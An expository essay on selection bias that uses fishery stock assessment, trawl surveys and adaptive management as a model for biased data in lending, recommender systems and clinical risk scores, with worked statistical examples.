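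If the price of fuel doubles, the profit per trip falls to $1,000 at the near ground and zero at the far one. With s at $1,000, 73% of trips go to the near ground and 27% to the far one. A model that left out fuel and fixed β at 1 would estimate from this shift that the far ground had lost 63% of its fish relative to the near one. The boats still going there would bring back 1.5 tonnes, which would be evidence against that estimate. But if fuel became so expensive that nobody went, there would be no catch data from the far ground with which to correct it.

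Changes in fuel prices affect where boats go without immediately affecting where fish are. An analyst can therefore see how boats respond to fuel costs and judge how much those costs explain the absence of boats from a ground. This works less well if fuel prices rise just as a stock declines. Alglave and colleagues name economic models of location choice as a next step for their approach. Saul, Brooks and Die (2020), in *How fisher behavior can bias stock assessment*, instead simulate the decisions of individual fishers in the Gulf of Mexico to test whether fleet data follow trends in the fish population.

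### Heckman's selection model

Economists face a similar problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. If people who would earn little stay out of work, the average wage among workers overstates the average that everyone could earn. In the 1970s, James Heckman developed a model with one equation for selection (here, who works) and another for the outcome (the wage). Unobserved influences on the two can be correlated, and that correlation plays a role similar to β.

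In lending, the model could apply to staff who approve loans partly on an impression that they don't record. Among approved applicants with the same form, the average profit on a loan is:

average profit = m + k × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here m is the average profit if the lender approved everyone with that form. The chance of approval is Φ(z), the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The constant k is positive if the staff's impressions help them pick profitable borrowers. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.75 when the chance of approval is 10% and 0.19 when it is 90%, so the harder it is to get a loan, the less typical the approved borrowers are.

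Suppose the lender has little money to lend in some weeks and approves 10% of these applicants, earning an average of $138 per loan. In other weeks it has plenty and approves 90%, earning an average of $60 per loan. Dividing the $78 difference in profit by the 1.56 difference in the ratio gives a k of about 50. Subtracting the correction from either average gives an m of about $50, which is what the lender would earn per loan if it approved everyone.

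The lender's budget can be used to correct for selection because it changes who gets a loan but not how profitable any applicant would be. If the budget is small because a recession is starting, however, it is related to profits and the correction is wrong. In the fishing example, fuel prices play the same role because they change where boats fish but not how many fish are there. The contraction method for bail decisions uses differences in judges' leniency in a similar way.

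Analysts can fit Heckman's model without such a variable, but the answer then depends on the assumption that the hidden influences follow a bell curve. The joint spatial model also depends on assumptions about shape, because it extends the relationship estimated on the fishing grounds to places with no catches.

### Ratings that people choose not to give

A missing rating can be informative, as in the earlier example of 500 viewers who left 100 good ratings and 25 bad ones. Half of the 500 viewers liked the film, but this can't be determined from the log alone. The log is consistent with any share from 20%, if everyone who liked the film rated it, to 95%, if everyone who disliked it did.

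Some recommender models estimate the chance that someone leaves a rating separately for each opinion they might hold. This requires more information than the totals provide. One source is a shadow variable, which is related to people's opinions but doesn't affect whether people with the same opinion leave a rating.

Suppose half of the 500 viewers are fans of the director. The fans leave 80 good ratings and 5 bad ones, and the others leave 20 of each. Let g be the chance that someone who liked the film rates it, and b the chance for someone who didn't. If fans and others have the same g and b, then:

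80/g + 5/b = 250

20/g + 20/b = 250

The only solution is g = 0.4 and b = 0.1, so 200 of the fans and 50 of the others liked the film, which together is half of the viewers. Heckman's model needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, while this method needs nearly the reverse.

The answer is wrong if fans are also more willing to leave ratings, and fragile if the two groups have similar tastes. Suppose 52% of the fans and 48% of the others liked the film. The fans would leave 52 good ratings and 12 bad ones, and the others 48 and 13. If one of the others' bad ratings had come from a fan instead, the counts would be 52 and 13 for the fans and 48 and 12 for the others, and the equations would have no solution. *The price of a weak shadow variable*, a 2026 reanalysis of German credit applications, is named after this kind of weakness.

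A company with no suitable variable can still work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change its conclusion. Suppose staff approve 60% of applicants with identical forms, and 4% of those borrowers default. If the odds of default among the refused applicants are between half and twice the odds among the approved ones, the default rate for the whole group is between 3.2% and 5.5%. If the odds can differ by up to a factor of five, the range is 2.7% to 9.3%, which is much narrower than the 2.4% to 42.4% calculated earlier without any limit.

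The company can't tell from the log which limit is right, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds. Similarly, when the data can't determine β, Diggle and colleagues suggest trying several plausible values and seeing how the map changes.

### Whether users and documents have a map

The joint spatial model needs a map whose distances are known before anyone fishes. For recommender systems, a possible substitute is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar users or documents close together. The analogy between embeddings and a sea map works only if the embeddings meet several conditions that real maps usually meet.

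A spatial model needs positions that don't come from the biased records. Latitude doesn't depend on where boats fish, but many recommenders use embeddings learned from clicks as the positions of documents. These positions are least reliable for documents the system rarely showed, which are the ones where the analyst needs them. An embedding based on a document's text avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have clicked on the document.

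Nearby points also need to have similar outcomes. Two articles on the same subject may be close together even if one is excellent and the other is full of mistakes. A company could check this by testing, in a random sample of cases, whether outcomes differ less between close pairs than between distant ones. Diggle and colleagues found that a preferential sample badly biases this comparison, because samples taken mostly where values are high understate how much the surface varies.

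The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Dividing each side of a flat map into ten gives 100 squares, and a fleet can visit all of them. Dividing each of ten characteristics of loan applicants into ten gives 10 billion cells. A lender with 10,000 applicants would leave nearly all the cells empty, whatever its policy. An empty cell is therefore informative only when compared with the number of people who could have been in it. The lender can make that comparison because it has the forms of everyone it refused, but the developers of the speech recognizer have no such list of the non-native users who left.

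Boats avoid a patch partly because skippers have evidence from sonar, radio or past trips that isn't in the analyst's data, so the boats' absence adds information. By contrast, if a lender's software decides only from the application form, its refusal adds nothing to what the form already contains. A joint model with a positive β would still treat the refusal as a sign of a bad borrower, and so count the software's earlier prediction as new evidence that the prediction was correct. In the example from Valdrighi and colleagues, where every applicant would have repaid, the joint model would reinforce the lender's mistake about the 90% it turned away.

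The approach suits choices people make using their own knowledge, such as a loan officer overriding the software or a viewer skipping a film. A video platform using it would need to record which films appeared on each person's screen. Scrolling past a film may reveal something about a person's taste, but if the platform never showed them the film, the fact that they didn't watch it reflects only what the platform had already predicted.

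## Independent surveys and random samples

With the spatial models in the previous section, researchers had to infer from the catches why boats had stayed away from a place. A scientific survey makes this unnecessary because scientists choose where to fish at random, with known probabilities. NAFO, an international body that manages fishing in the northwest Atlantic, warned in a 1980 manual that catch rates had become less reliable and that advice on fishing therefore depended much more on research surveys. A company can similarly choose some of its loans, videos or patients at random.

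### How a trawl survey works

The trawl surveys off eastern Canada and the northeastern US use stratified random sampling:

1. Scientists divide the survey area into small units. In an example from FAO, the UN's food agency, each unit covers about 38 square miles and normally gets at most one haul.
2. They group the units into larger areas, called strata, according to depth and how densely they expect fish to live there.
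3. They decide how many hauls to make in each stratum. The US Northeast survey allocates them roughly by area, with at least three per stratum, according to Foley, Politis and Rago, in *Evaluation of alternative statistical sampling designs for the NEFSC Bottom Trawl Survey*.
4. They choose units at random within each stratum, giving every unit the same chance.
5. At each chosen unit, or station, the crew tows a standard net at a set speed for a set time, whether or not there seem to be fish.

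The last step takes a lot of standardizing. *Northeast Fisheries Science Center bottom trawl survey protocols* (Politis, Galbraith and colleagues, 2014), the manual for a single US survey ship, is 138 pages long.

The survey's index of abundance is an average weighted by area:

index = sum over strata of (A_h / A) × y_h

A_h is the area of stratum h, A is the total area, and y_h is the average catch per haul in that stratum.

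Suppose a survey covers a shallow bank of 2,000 square kilometers and 8,000 square kilometers of deeper water. Four hauls on the bank average 50 kilograms of cod, and six hauls in deep water average 5. Weighted by area, the index is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 kilograms per haul. If commercial boats used the same net but made nine-tenths of their hauls on the bank, they would average 45.5 kilograms per haul.

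If the deep-water cod then disappear while the bank stays as it was, the index falls to 10. This 29% drop matches the share of the stock that has gone. The boats might respond by fishing only on the bank, and their catch rate would rise to 50.

The scientists in this example also sampled the bank more heavily, and a plain average of their ten hauls would have been 23. The area weights correct for this, because each haul on the bank represents 500 square kilometers and each haul in deep water represents 1,333. This is the same method as inverse propensity weighting, except that the probabilities don't have to be estimated. Scientists can therefore use what they know about where the fish are to decide how many hauls each stratum gets, without biasing the index.

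The drawback of a random survey is noise. According to the NAFO manual, catches of one species can vary by up to 75% of their average even within a small area. With that much variation in both strata, the index of 14 has a standard error of about 4, so a 29% decline could easily go unnoticed in a single year. Ten times as many hauls would cut the standard error to about 1.2.

### Ships, nets and missing fish

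A survey removes the link between fish density and where the ship goes, but its catches still depend on catchability. DeFilippo et al. (2023) note that assessors usually assume a constant relationship between a survey index and abundance. The index gives the right trend if the net catches the same share of the fish in its path every year. If the net catches 40% one year and 30% the next, the index falls by a quarter even when abundance has not changed.

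A new ship can cause such a change. Canada has been replacing two survey ships, and *Overview of trips and sets in the 2021-2023 comparative fishing program* (Silver, Makrides and colleagues) describes the trips it made to compare old and new vessels. *Results of comparative fishing between the CCGS John Cabot and MV Calvert* (Trueman, Wheeland and colleagues, 2026) reports a second comparison, from 2023 and 2024. If a new ship catches 25% more than an old one in the same conditions, scientists can divide its later catches by 1.25. A company that changes the staff or software grading its random sample needs a similar comparison between the old and new graders.

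A survey also has to cover the whole stock. Canada's autumn survey off Newfoundland and Labrador is designed to cover 515,000 square kilometers, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Newfoundland and Labrador Region Multi-Species Survey Trawl-Mounted CTD Profiles*. It may still miss some northern cod.

The department's 2026 assessment of that stock uses survey data from 1983 to 2025, but has none for 2004, 2021 or 2022. The 2025 survey covered most of the area, with fewer hauls than usual and gaps in division 3K, where boats took nearly half of that year's catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says its model doesn't account for the uncertainty this adds. The model's 95% range for the 2026 spawning stock, 423,000 to 696,000 tonnes, is therefore probably too narrow.

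Some cod may also have moved outside the area the survey covers. The department suggests that they may be spending the winter in inshore waters or spreading north into division 2H, which Canada manages separately. In either case, the index would understate the number of fish.

Tags should have provided a check. Scientists tag fish, release them and count how many tags fishers send back. If 4% of the tags come back, boats have probably caught about 4% of the fish, so a catch of 28,000 tonnes implies a stock of 700,000 tonnes. If only 2% come back, the same catch implies 1.4 million.

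The reported catch of northern cod more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 13,083 tonnes to 28,245, but tag returns did not rise. The estimated share of the stock being caught was therefore lower when based on tags than when based on the survey and catch records. The tag-based estimate may have been right if the survey was missing fish. But it may have been too low, either because fishers had become less willing to return tags or because scientists had tagged too few cod in the north, where the stock seems to be growing.

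The department left out all tag data from 2020 onwards as an interim measure. This stopped the model's past estimates from changing repeatedly as new data arrived, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The department says the low returns need further investigation. Canada raised the cod quotas by 55% in June 2026, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).

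*Canadian (Newfoundland And Labrador Region) Multi-Species Research Vessel Bottom Trawl Survey Report* (Rideout, Wheeland and colleagues, 2026) documents when and where the 2025 surveys sampled, so the surveys' gaps are public. A company could keep a similar record of the random cases it planned to check but didn't.

### Losing part of a survey

The US Northeast survey supplies data for managing more than 50 stocks. In spring 2026 it completed 274 of 377 planned stations, or 73%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Spring Bottom Trawl Survey Completed in Northeast* (2026). The survey had moved to a sister ship, and it lost time to construction delays, faulty winches, staffing problems and bad weather. NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Fall Bottom Trawl Survey Completed in Northeast* reports that the previous autumn's survey completed only 258 stations, or 68%.

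In both seasons, the scientists spread out the missed stations so that they could still sample the whole area. If the missed stations are random, the index stays unbiased and its standard error grows by about 17% with 274 stations, or 21% with 258. Losses to weather aren't entirely random, since some grounds are more exposed than others, but abandoning a stratum would usually be worse. In the earlier example, skipping the bank would lower the estimate from 14 kilograms per haul to 5.

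In *Effort in, assessment confidence out*, Perl, Bolser and colleagues (2025) randomly removed hauls from past US West Coast surveys and recalculated the indices for six species. With only 20% of the hauls, the indices were noisier but showed no significant bias. The project is at an early stage, and the effect on a full assessment may be more complicated. For shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish, the assessment model followed the catch data more closely when it had fewer survey hauls. A survey with fewer hauls can therefore give the fishery's own records more influence on the assessment, even if the survey remains unbiased.

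Survey cuts are riskier when they are concentrated in one place. When researchers thinned a North Pacific trawl survey and dropped its deepest strata, the estimates changed substantially for sablefish, which prefer deep water, but not for Pacific cod and two other species. Yalcin, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits of spatiotemporal and design-based index standardization*, suggest that spatial models may reduce the bias from such gaps.

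Fishery data can replace a lost survey only under fairly narrow conditions. In the skipjack tuna simulations described earlier, an index from fleet data remained reliable as long as the boats covered enough of the region, but the simulated stock didn't contract. Even when markets and regulations are stable, a fleet isn't equivalent to a survey because, as Saul and colleagues point out, skippers still choose where to go each day to fill orders and make a profit.

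Catch rates probably substitute best for survey data when a long survey series has a short gap. If a fleet's catch rate has been three times the survey index for ten years, an assessor can divide the catch rate by three to estimate the index for a missing year. But the northern cod catch rate may have followed the stock for about a decade before diverging from it in 1989, when an accurate index mattered most.

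In tests on an assessment of cisco, a freshwater fish, running acoustic surveys less often harmed the assessment more than sampling less of the catch did, probably because the latest survey was then further out of date. Fishery data can also become scarce just when a stock is in trouble, because managers cut the quota and boats fish less. In simulations of a rebuilding rockfish stock, this loss of data made estimates of the spawning stock more variable.

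Budget cuts may make gaps more common. In May 2025 the Council Coordination Committee (2025), which represents the eight US regional fishery councils, told a member of Congress that cuts at NOAA had reduced survey capacity. It expected one survey to be canceled, which would have sampled ocean quahogs, a kind of clam, on Georges Bank for the first time since 2016. The Gulf of Mexico had also lost funding for the staff who met passenger fishing boats at the dock and checked their catches. Without those checks, the boats' logbooks aren't considered suitable for assessments, even though they go back to 1986.

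The committee expected greater uncertainty to lead to lower catch limits for many stocks. Fishers therefore have a reason to want good surveys, even if the results might be unfavorable. A video platform that stops showing random videos faces no similar penalty for having less information.

### Loans granted at random

The random loans at Monedo, the online lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied, worked like a survey of its applicants. The lender approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, and borrowers missed payments for at least three months in a row on 66% of them, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans it had approved in the usual way. With 1,967 loans in the random sample, the margin of error on the 66% figure is only about 2 percentage points.

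Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to test the corrections described earlier. They used several methods to predict what share of a new model's approved loans would go bad, then compared the predictions with the results on the random sample.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Use accepted applicants only | 3.6 |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 11.7 |
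| Bayesian evaluation | 1.3 |

Bayesian evaluation uses an existing score to set each refused applicant's chance of default, fills in the missing outcomes at random many times, and averages the results. The doubly robust estimator was the worst of the four, despite its theoretical protections. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it because a refusal produces no outcome, and the data had 2,409 features, which made outcomes hard to predict. Without the random loans, nobody could have known that this more sophisticated correction was making things worse. The ranking might differ at another lender.

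The obvious objection is the cost of the bad loans. In their business calculations, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender also loses half of what a defaulter owes, it earns $65 on a good loan and loses $155 on a bad one. At a 66% bad rate, it would lose about $158,000 on 1,967 loans. This estimate rests on assumptions rather than Monedo's accounts, so it shows only the rough scale of the loss.

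The same calculations suggest that better evaluation could raise returns by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. At best, the sample would then pay for itself after about 7,400 loans. Researchers can also reuse a sample. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) had already used the same lender's random loans.

Smaller loans reduce the cost. In a trial in Nigeria, an app-based lender automatically approved half of its new applicants regardless of their credit scores, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Initial loan limits ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75. The trial studied how digital loans affect borrowers' welfare, but a lender could use the same design to learn who repays. However, someone who repays $10 may not repay $1,000, so results from small test loans might not hold for larger ones.

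Borrowers can be harmed too, because a person who can't repay may end up with more debt and a damaged credit record. A lender could waive the interest or promise not to report missed payments, but these terms might change who repays. It could at least exclude people whom a loan would clearly harm, as long as it says that the results don't cover them.

### How many loans an audit needs

The hypothetical lender in the recession example refused 7,000 of its 10,000 applicants. Among the 3,000 it approved, 4% defaulted, but its log left open any default rate from 1.2% to 71.2% for the whole pool. It could narrow this range by approving some of the refused applicants at random. The usual formula for the number it needs is:

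n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected default rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. When p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 385.

Suppose the lender approves 400 and half of them default. The estimated default rate for the whole pool is then 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 50%, or 36.2%, with a margin of about 3.4 points either way. This narrows the range from 70 points to about 7. On the loan terms above, the lender would lose about $18,000 on the audit.

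The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the population, so a lender with 7 million refused applicants could also use a sample of 385. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans. Estimates for subgroups also require more loans, because 400 loans split evenly among ten kinds of applicant would leave 40 for each, with a margin of about 15 points. An audit of this size can show that a model's predictions are wrong for refused applicants, but it is probably too small to train a replacement.

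### Videos shown at random

Random recommendations are usually cheaper than random loans, because a user can simply skip a bad video. Several public datasets contain them.

| Dataset | People | Items shown at random | Random records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 ratings |
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 ratings |
| Open Bandit | Not identified | 80 | 2.7 million showings |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1.2 million showings |

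For Coat and Yahoo! R3, researchers asked people to rate randomly chosen items, 16 per person for Coat and 10 for Yahoo! R3. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that so few ratings may not capture the range of a person's interests, which makes evaluations noisy. Open Bandit has far more records but covers only 80 items.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) collected the *KuaiRand* data inside Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, the app sometimes replaced one video in a selected user's list of recommendations with a random one, without the user's knowledge. On average, each person in the final dataset saw 43 random videos, and each video appeared 156 times.

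The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including how long people watched, which it could measure even when they chose not to leave a rating.

KuaiRand still isn't a random sample of the app's users or videos. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which probably favored heavy users. There were only 7,583 random videos, compared with 32 million in the ordinary recommendations. The data can show what people think of the other videos only if the random ones resemble them.

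Gao and colleagues don't report how the random videos affected total viewing, and they kept the replacement rate secret for commercial reasons. If a platform made 1% of its videos random and people watched those half as long as the others, total viewing would fall by 0.5%. Pinterest accepted this kind of loss with its random pins.

### Patients whose doctors see no score

Hospitals face a different problem because a risk score can change the outcomes it predicts. To address this, a hospital hides the score from the doctors of some patients, called a holdout group, and trains the next version on this group alone. These patients can still have any treatment. Patients who had a high score but went untreated are a poor substitute, because their doctors may have had a reason not to treat them.

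Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give a formula for choosing the group's size:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n patients. A larger held-out group improves the score but leaves more patients without one.

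Suppose a health service has 400,000 patients, and a perfect score would prevent two cases of an illness per 1,000 patients. A score trained on n people falls short of a perfect one by 0.5/n cases per patient. The extra cases, compared with giving everyone a perfect score, would be roughly:

| Patients held out | Extra cases in the holdout group | Extra cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
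| 1,000 | 2 | 200 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 19,000 | 38 | 10 | 48 |

The best size for the held-out group is about 10,000 patients. Holding out 9,000 too few causes 162 additional cases, while holding out 9,000 too many causes only 8, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring on the large side. In this example, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a service with four times as many patients would need to hold out only twice as many.

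They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can help prevent with aspirin. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one version of the method put the best holdout size at 10,271 and another at 13,313. Either size would result in about 8,170 expected cases in total, compared with the roughly 9,000 their figures imply if no score were used. Their figures also imply that the women in the smaller holdout group would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if their doctors had seen the score. They used synthetic records to estimate how quickly the score improves with more data, so these numbers are only an illustration.

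Even 17 additional cases would seriously harm people who hadn't agreed to take the risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose the hold-out group.

| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random individuals | They represent the population | Doctors withhold useful information without explicit consent |
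| Everyone in randomly chosen hospitals or areas | Doctors treat all their patients alike | Care depends on where people live, and the areas may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients agree to take part | Volunteers differ from other patients |

Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout group can be justified because an inaccurate score could harm patients across the whole population. But they accept that a holdout may be wrong, even with volunteers, if going without the score could cause serious harm. Two of the people making this argument, Aslett and Liley, also helped develop the holdout method.

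To protect patients, a hospital might always show doctors the highest risk scores. The holdout group would then contain none of the riskiest patients, and the next model would have to extrapolate to predict their outcomes when doctors aren't warned. A lender with a strict cutoff creates the same lack of overlap.

The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether a score helps or harms patients, as with the kidney alerts mentioned earlier. A random holdout group can reveal harm as well as provide training data, because the score is the only planned difference between that group and the other patients.

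### Rare cases and people already changed

A random audit can miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. If experts check 3,000 conversations at random, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

The company could instead build a filter that flags suspicious conversations. Suppose the filter flags 1% of all conversations and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Experts who check 3,000 flagged conversations can expect to find about 27 cases. This is much better for finding examples to fix, but it doesn't show how many the filter misses. If the experts also check 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations is dangerous. Their upper limit for the overall rate would still be about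 ten times the true rate.

A random sample is also drawn from a list, and the list may already reflect the model's influence. A company whose speech recognizer drove away non-native speakers could sample its remaining users perfectly and still miss the people who left. To reach them, it would need a list that its own product didn't create, such as a census or an electoral register.

Other people remain on the list, but treatment prompted by an earlier score has already changed their risk. Suppose patients have a 40% risk of an emergency admission, and a drug reduces it to 20%. If 30% of a new holdout group already take the drug because of an earlier score, the group's average risk will be 34% instead of 40%, even though the hospital has hidden the new score from their doctors. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say they don't explicitly model such long-term effects. Keeping the same patients in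 the holdout group for many years would reduce the problem, but those patients would go without the score for much longer.

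## Experimental fishing, closed areas and deliberate exploration

A survey ship can estimate how many fish there are now, but because it leaves the fishing unchanged, it can't show how the stock would respond to much lighter or heavier fishing that nobody has tried. Managers can find out by deliberately raising or lowering the amount of fishing. They can also close some waters to fishing so that a wrong estimate does less damage.

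### Fishing to learn

Managers usually pick the model that best fits past data and set the catch as if that model were correct. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, warned that this can keep a fishery at a suboptimal level without ever producing the data to show it. Similarly, a lender that keeps turning away good customers never gets the repayment data that would show its mistake.

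Their example was sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, in the years between the very large runs that come every fourth year. Managers were letting about 1 million fish spawn each year, and two curves fitted the past data about equally well:

crowding curve: R = S × e^(1.9 − 0.44 × S)

plateau curve: R = S / (0.1237 + 0.1025 × S)

S is the number of spawning fish and R is the number of adults that return a generation later, both in millions. On the crowding curve, too many spawners get in each other's way, so fewer young survive. On the plateau curve, extra spawners always add some returning adults, but each adds fewer than the last. With 1 million spawners, the curves differ by only 3%, which random variation in survival would easily hide. With 3 million, the plateau curve predicts 30% more returning adults than the crowding curve.

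Walters and Hilborn compared three trials with the existing policy. After each trial, managers would adopt the best policy for whichever curve turned out to be right.

| Spawners per year | Length of trial | Predicted returns, crowding / plateau | Total catch if crowding is right | Total catch if plateau is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | No trial | 4.3 / 4.4 | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million | 15 years | 5.2 / 5.4 | 77.8 | 108.2 |
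| 2.0 million | 5 years | 5.5 / 6.1 | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3.0 million | 3 years | 5.4 / 7.0 | 71.7 | 110.6 |

The predicted returns follow from the two formulas. The total catches, in millions of fish, come from simulations that discounted future catches by 4% per generation.

Bigger changes give quicker answers but lose more fish if the crowding curve is right. The three-year trial would reduce the catch by 5.5 million fish in that case and increase it by 18.2 million if the other curve is right. The mildest trial loses no fish under either curve, because 1 million spawners was too few under both. A manager who gave the crowding curve a 70% chance should therefore choose the 1.5 million trial, which has an expected catch of 86.9 million fish, compared with 81.8 million for no trial. Walters and Hilborn say 2 million becomes the better choice when the chance of crowding falls below 40%, though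 the threshold works out to about 53% from the totals in their table.

The lengths of the trials depend partly on judgment. To set them, one researcher secretly chose a curve and simulated data from it, while the other watched the data until he was sure which curve it was. An overconfident manager would stop a trial too early and might adopt the wrong policy.

This approach is called active adaptive management. In the passive version, managers update their model as data arrive but never change the fishing in order to learn, so they depend on accidental changes. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, gives the example of the First World War, which kept boats out of the North Sea. What happened to the fish convinced people that overfishing was real.

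### The North West Shelf

Sainsbury applied the active approach to Australia's North West Shelf, where Taiwanese boats had been trawling since 1972. Research surveys in the 1960s found that emperors and snappers, which Australian trap fishers wanted, made up 40% to 60% of the fish by weight. By 1983 they made up about 10%, and less valuable threadfin bream and lizardfish had increased. The surveys' total catch rate showed no significant trend, so it did not reveal this change in species.

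Trawling might have reduced emperors and snappers by catching them, by helping species that competed with them, or by damaging their habitat, since it had also torn up sponges and other large seabed animals. In photographs of the seabed, emperors appeared about seven times as often where these large animals were present as where there were none. But past records couldn't separate these explanations, because the trawlers had caught fish and removed sponges at the same time.

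Sainsbury compared four models of the fish community. Under three of them, the best choice was the same low level of trap fishing, so finding out which of the three was right had no practical value. The best level was three times as high under the fourth model, in which habitat mattered. Sainsbury then estimated what different plans would be worth to Australia.

| Plan | Expected value, millions of Australian dollars |
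|---|---|
| Continue licensed trawling | 10.0 |
| Switch at once to the trap fishery that looks best | 35.4 |
| Continue trawling with yearly surveys for five years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Stop fishing for two years, try traps for three, then choose | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and keep trawling the other half | 40.6 |
| Learn the right model immediately, at no cost | 45.8 |

The best experiment was worth $5.2 million more than an immediate switch, half of what perfect knowledge of the fish would have added. Surveys without a change in the fishing added almost nothing, and after ten years of waiting the value fell to $29.7 million. The experiments also tested whether a trap fishery could grow in a region so remote, which no survey of fish could have shown.

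Officials closed part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another part in 1987, leaving three areas with different histories of fishing. They acted partly for other reasons and never formally adopted adaptive management. Fish increased in the closed areas, which attracted Australian trawlers in 1988. Sainsbury hadn't anticipated these trawlers in the analysis, and officials had to restrict them to keep some areas free of trawling.

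A 1997 analysis found some recovery of both the seabed animals and the fish that live among them, which supported the habitat explanation. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues returned to the shelf in 2017 and sampled 100 sites (*Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, 2021). Sponge catches were similar to those of 1963 and higher than those of 1995 to 1997. Their simulations suggested that seabed life across the region was within a few percent of its level before trawling.

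Results varied within the region. Fish increased significantly in the area where trawling was still fairly heavy, but not in one closed since 1998, which Keesing and colleagues suspect never had much sponge habitat. Fish declined in another area, most of it inside a marine park closed since 1993, and the researchers can't explain why. With only a few large areas to compare, differences in the seabed can easily look like effects of fishing. The evidence that the region recovered after heavy trawling stopped is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one closure.

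Few fisheries have gone even this far. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed about 100 attempts at adaptive management, in fisheries and in conservation more widely. Most never led to an experiment, and the few that did had serious monitoring problems. He attributed the failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a program. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a review of research on biodiversity, also concludes that the approach has rarely improved outcomes.

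The North West Shelf was an unusually easy place to experiment. Sainsbury notes that the existing fishery was worth little, the fleet could fish elsewhere, and the fish were short-lived enough to respond quickly. Experiments are even easier on a video platform, which can change what a small share of its users see and record their responses automatically. It also has millions of users to compare, whereas the North West Shelf experiment had three areas of sea.

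### Trying options that don't look best

Machine-learning researchers study this choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A system repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. If it always takes the option with the best record, it may never discover that another is better. Exploration means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't look best to learn about it.

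The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability, epsilon, the system chooses at random, and otherwise it chooses the option with the best record. Thompson sampling explores more when the system is more uncertain. For each option, it draws a random value from the range that the data make plausible, then chooses the option with the highest draw.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers liked an established video, and 1 of 3 liked a new one. A system that never explores would show only the established video, even if 70% of people would like the new one. With epsilon at 10%, the system picks between the two at random for 10% of viewers, so 5% of viewers see the new video.

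Thompson sampling often uses a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates, to represent the evidence about each video. If all rates start out equally likely, the curve's average after N showings and L likes is (L + 1) / (N + 2). The new video's average is 40%, but its curve is so wide that a random draw from it beats a draw from the established video's curve about 18% of the time. If only 33 of 100 viewers go on to like the new video, its curve narrows and the system practically stops showing it. Epsilon-greedy would keep showing it to 5% of viewers, which lowers the share of viewers who like what they are shown from 60% to about 58.7% for as long as the system runs.

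Thompson sampling therefore wastes fewer showings, but its records are harder to use for other purposes. Epsilon-greedy gives every video a known minimum chance of appearing, so an analyst can later reweight the log. Thompson sampling can reduce that chance almost to zero, so overlap fails in practice. A company that wants both good recommendations and an accurate measure of its whole catalog might use Thompson sampling for most of its exploration and keep a small random sample.

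### A live test on a video platform

The benefit of exploration is hard to measure because it appears late and spreads to users who didn't explore. An ordinary experiment would let some users explore and compare them with users who don't. But if the explorers discover a good video, the system soon recommends it to everyone, and the difference between the groups disappears. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own videos. Each group's share of the videos matched its share of the users, such as 5% of each, because a few users exploring the entire catalog would hardly have changed it.

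One group had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those slots and had to succeed on its own. The researchers counted how many videos did so:

| Positive responses after leaving the reserved slots | Change in the number of videos reaching that level |
|---|---|
| More than 100 in 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 in 7 days | +59% |
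| More than 10,000 in 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million in 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million in 3 months | +54% |

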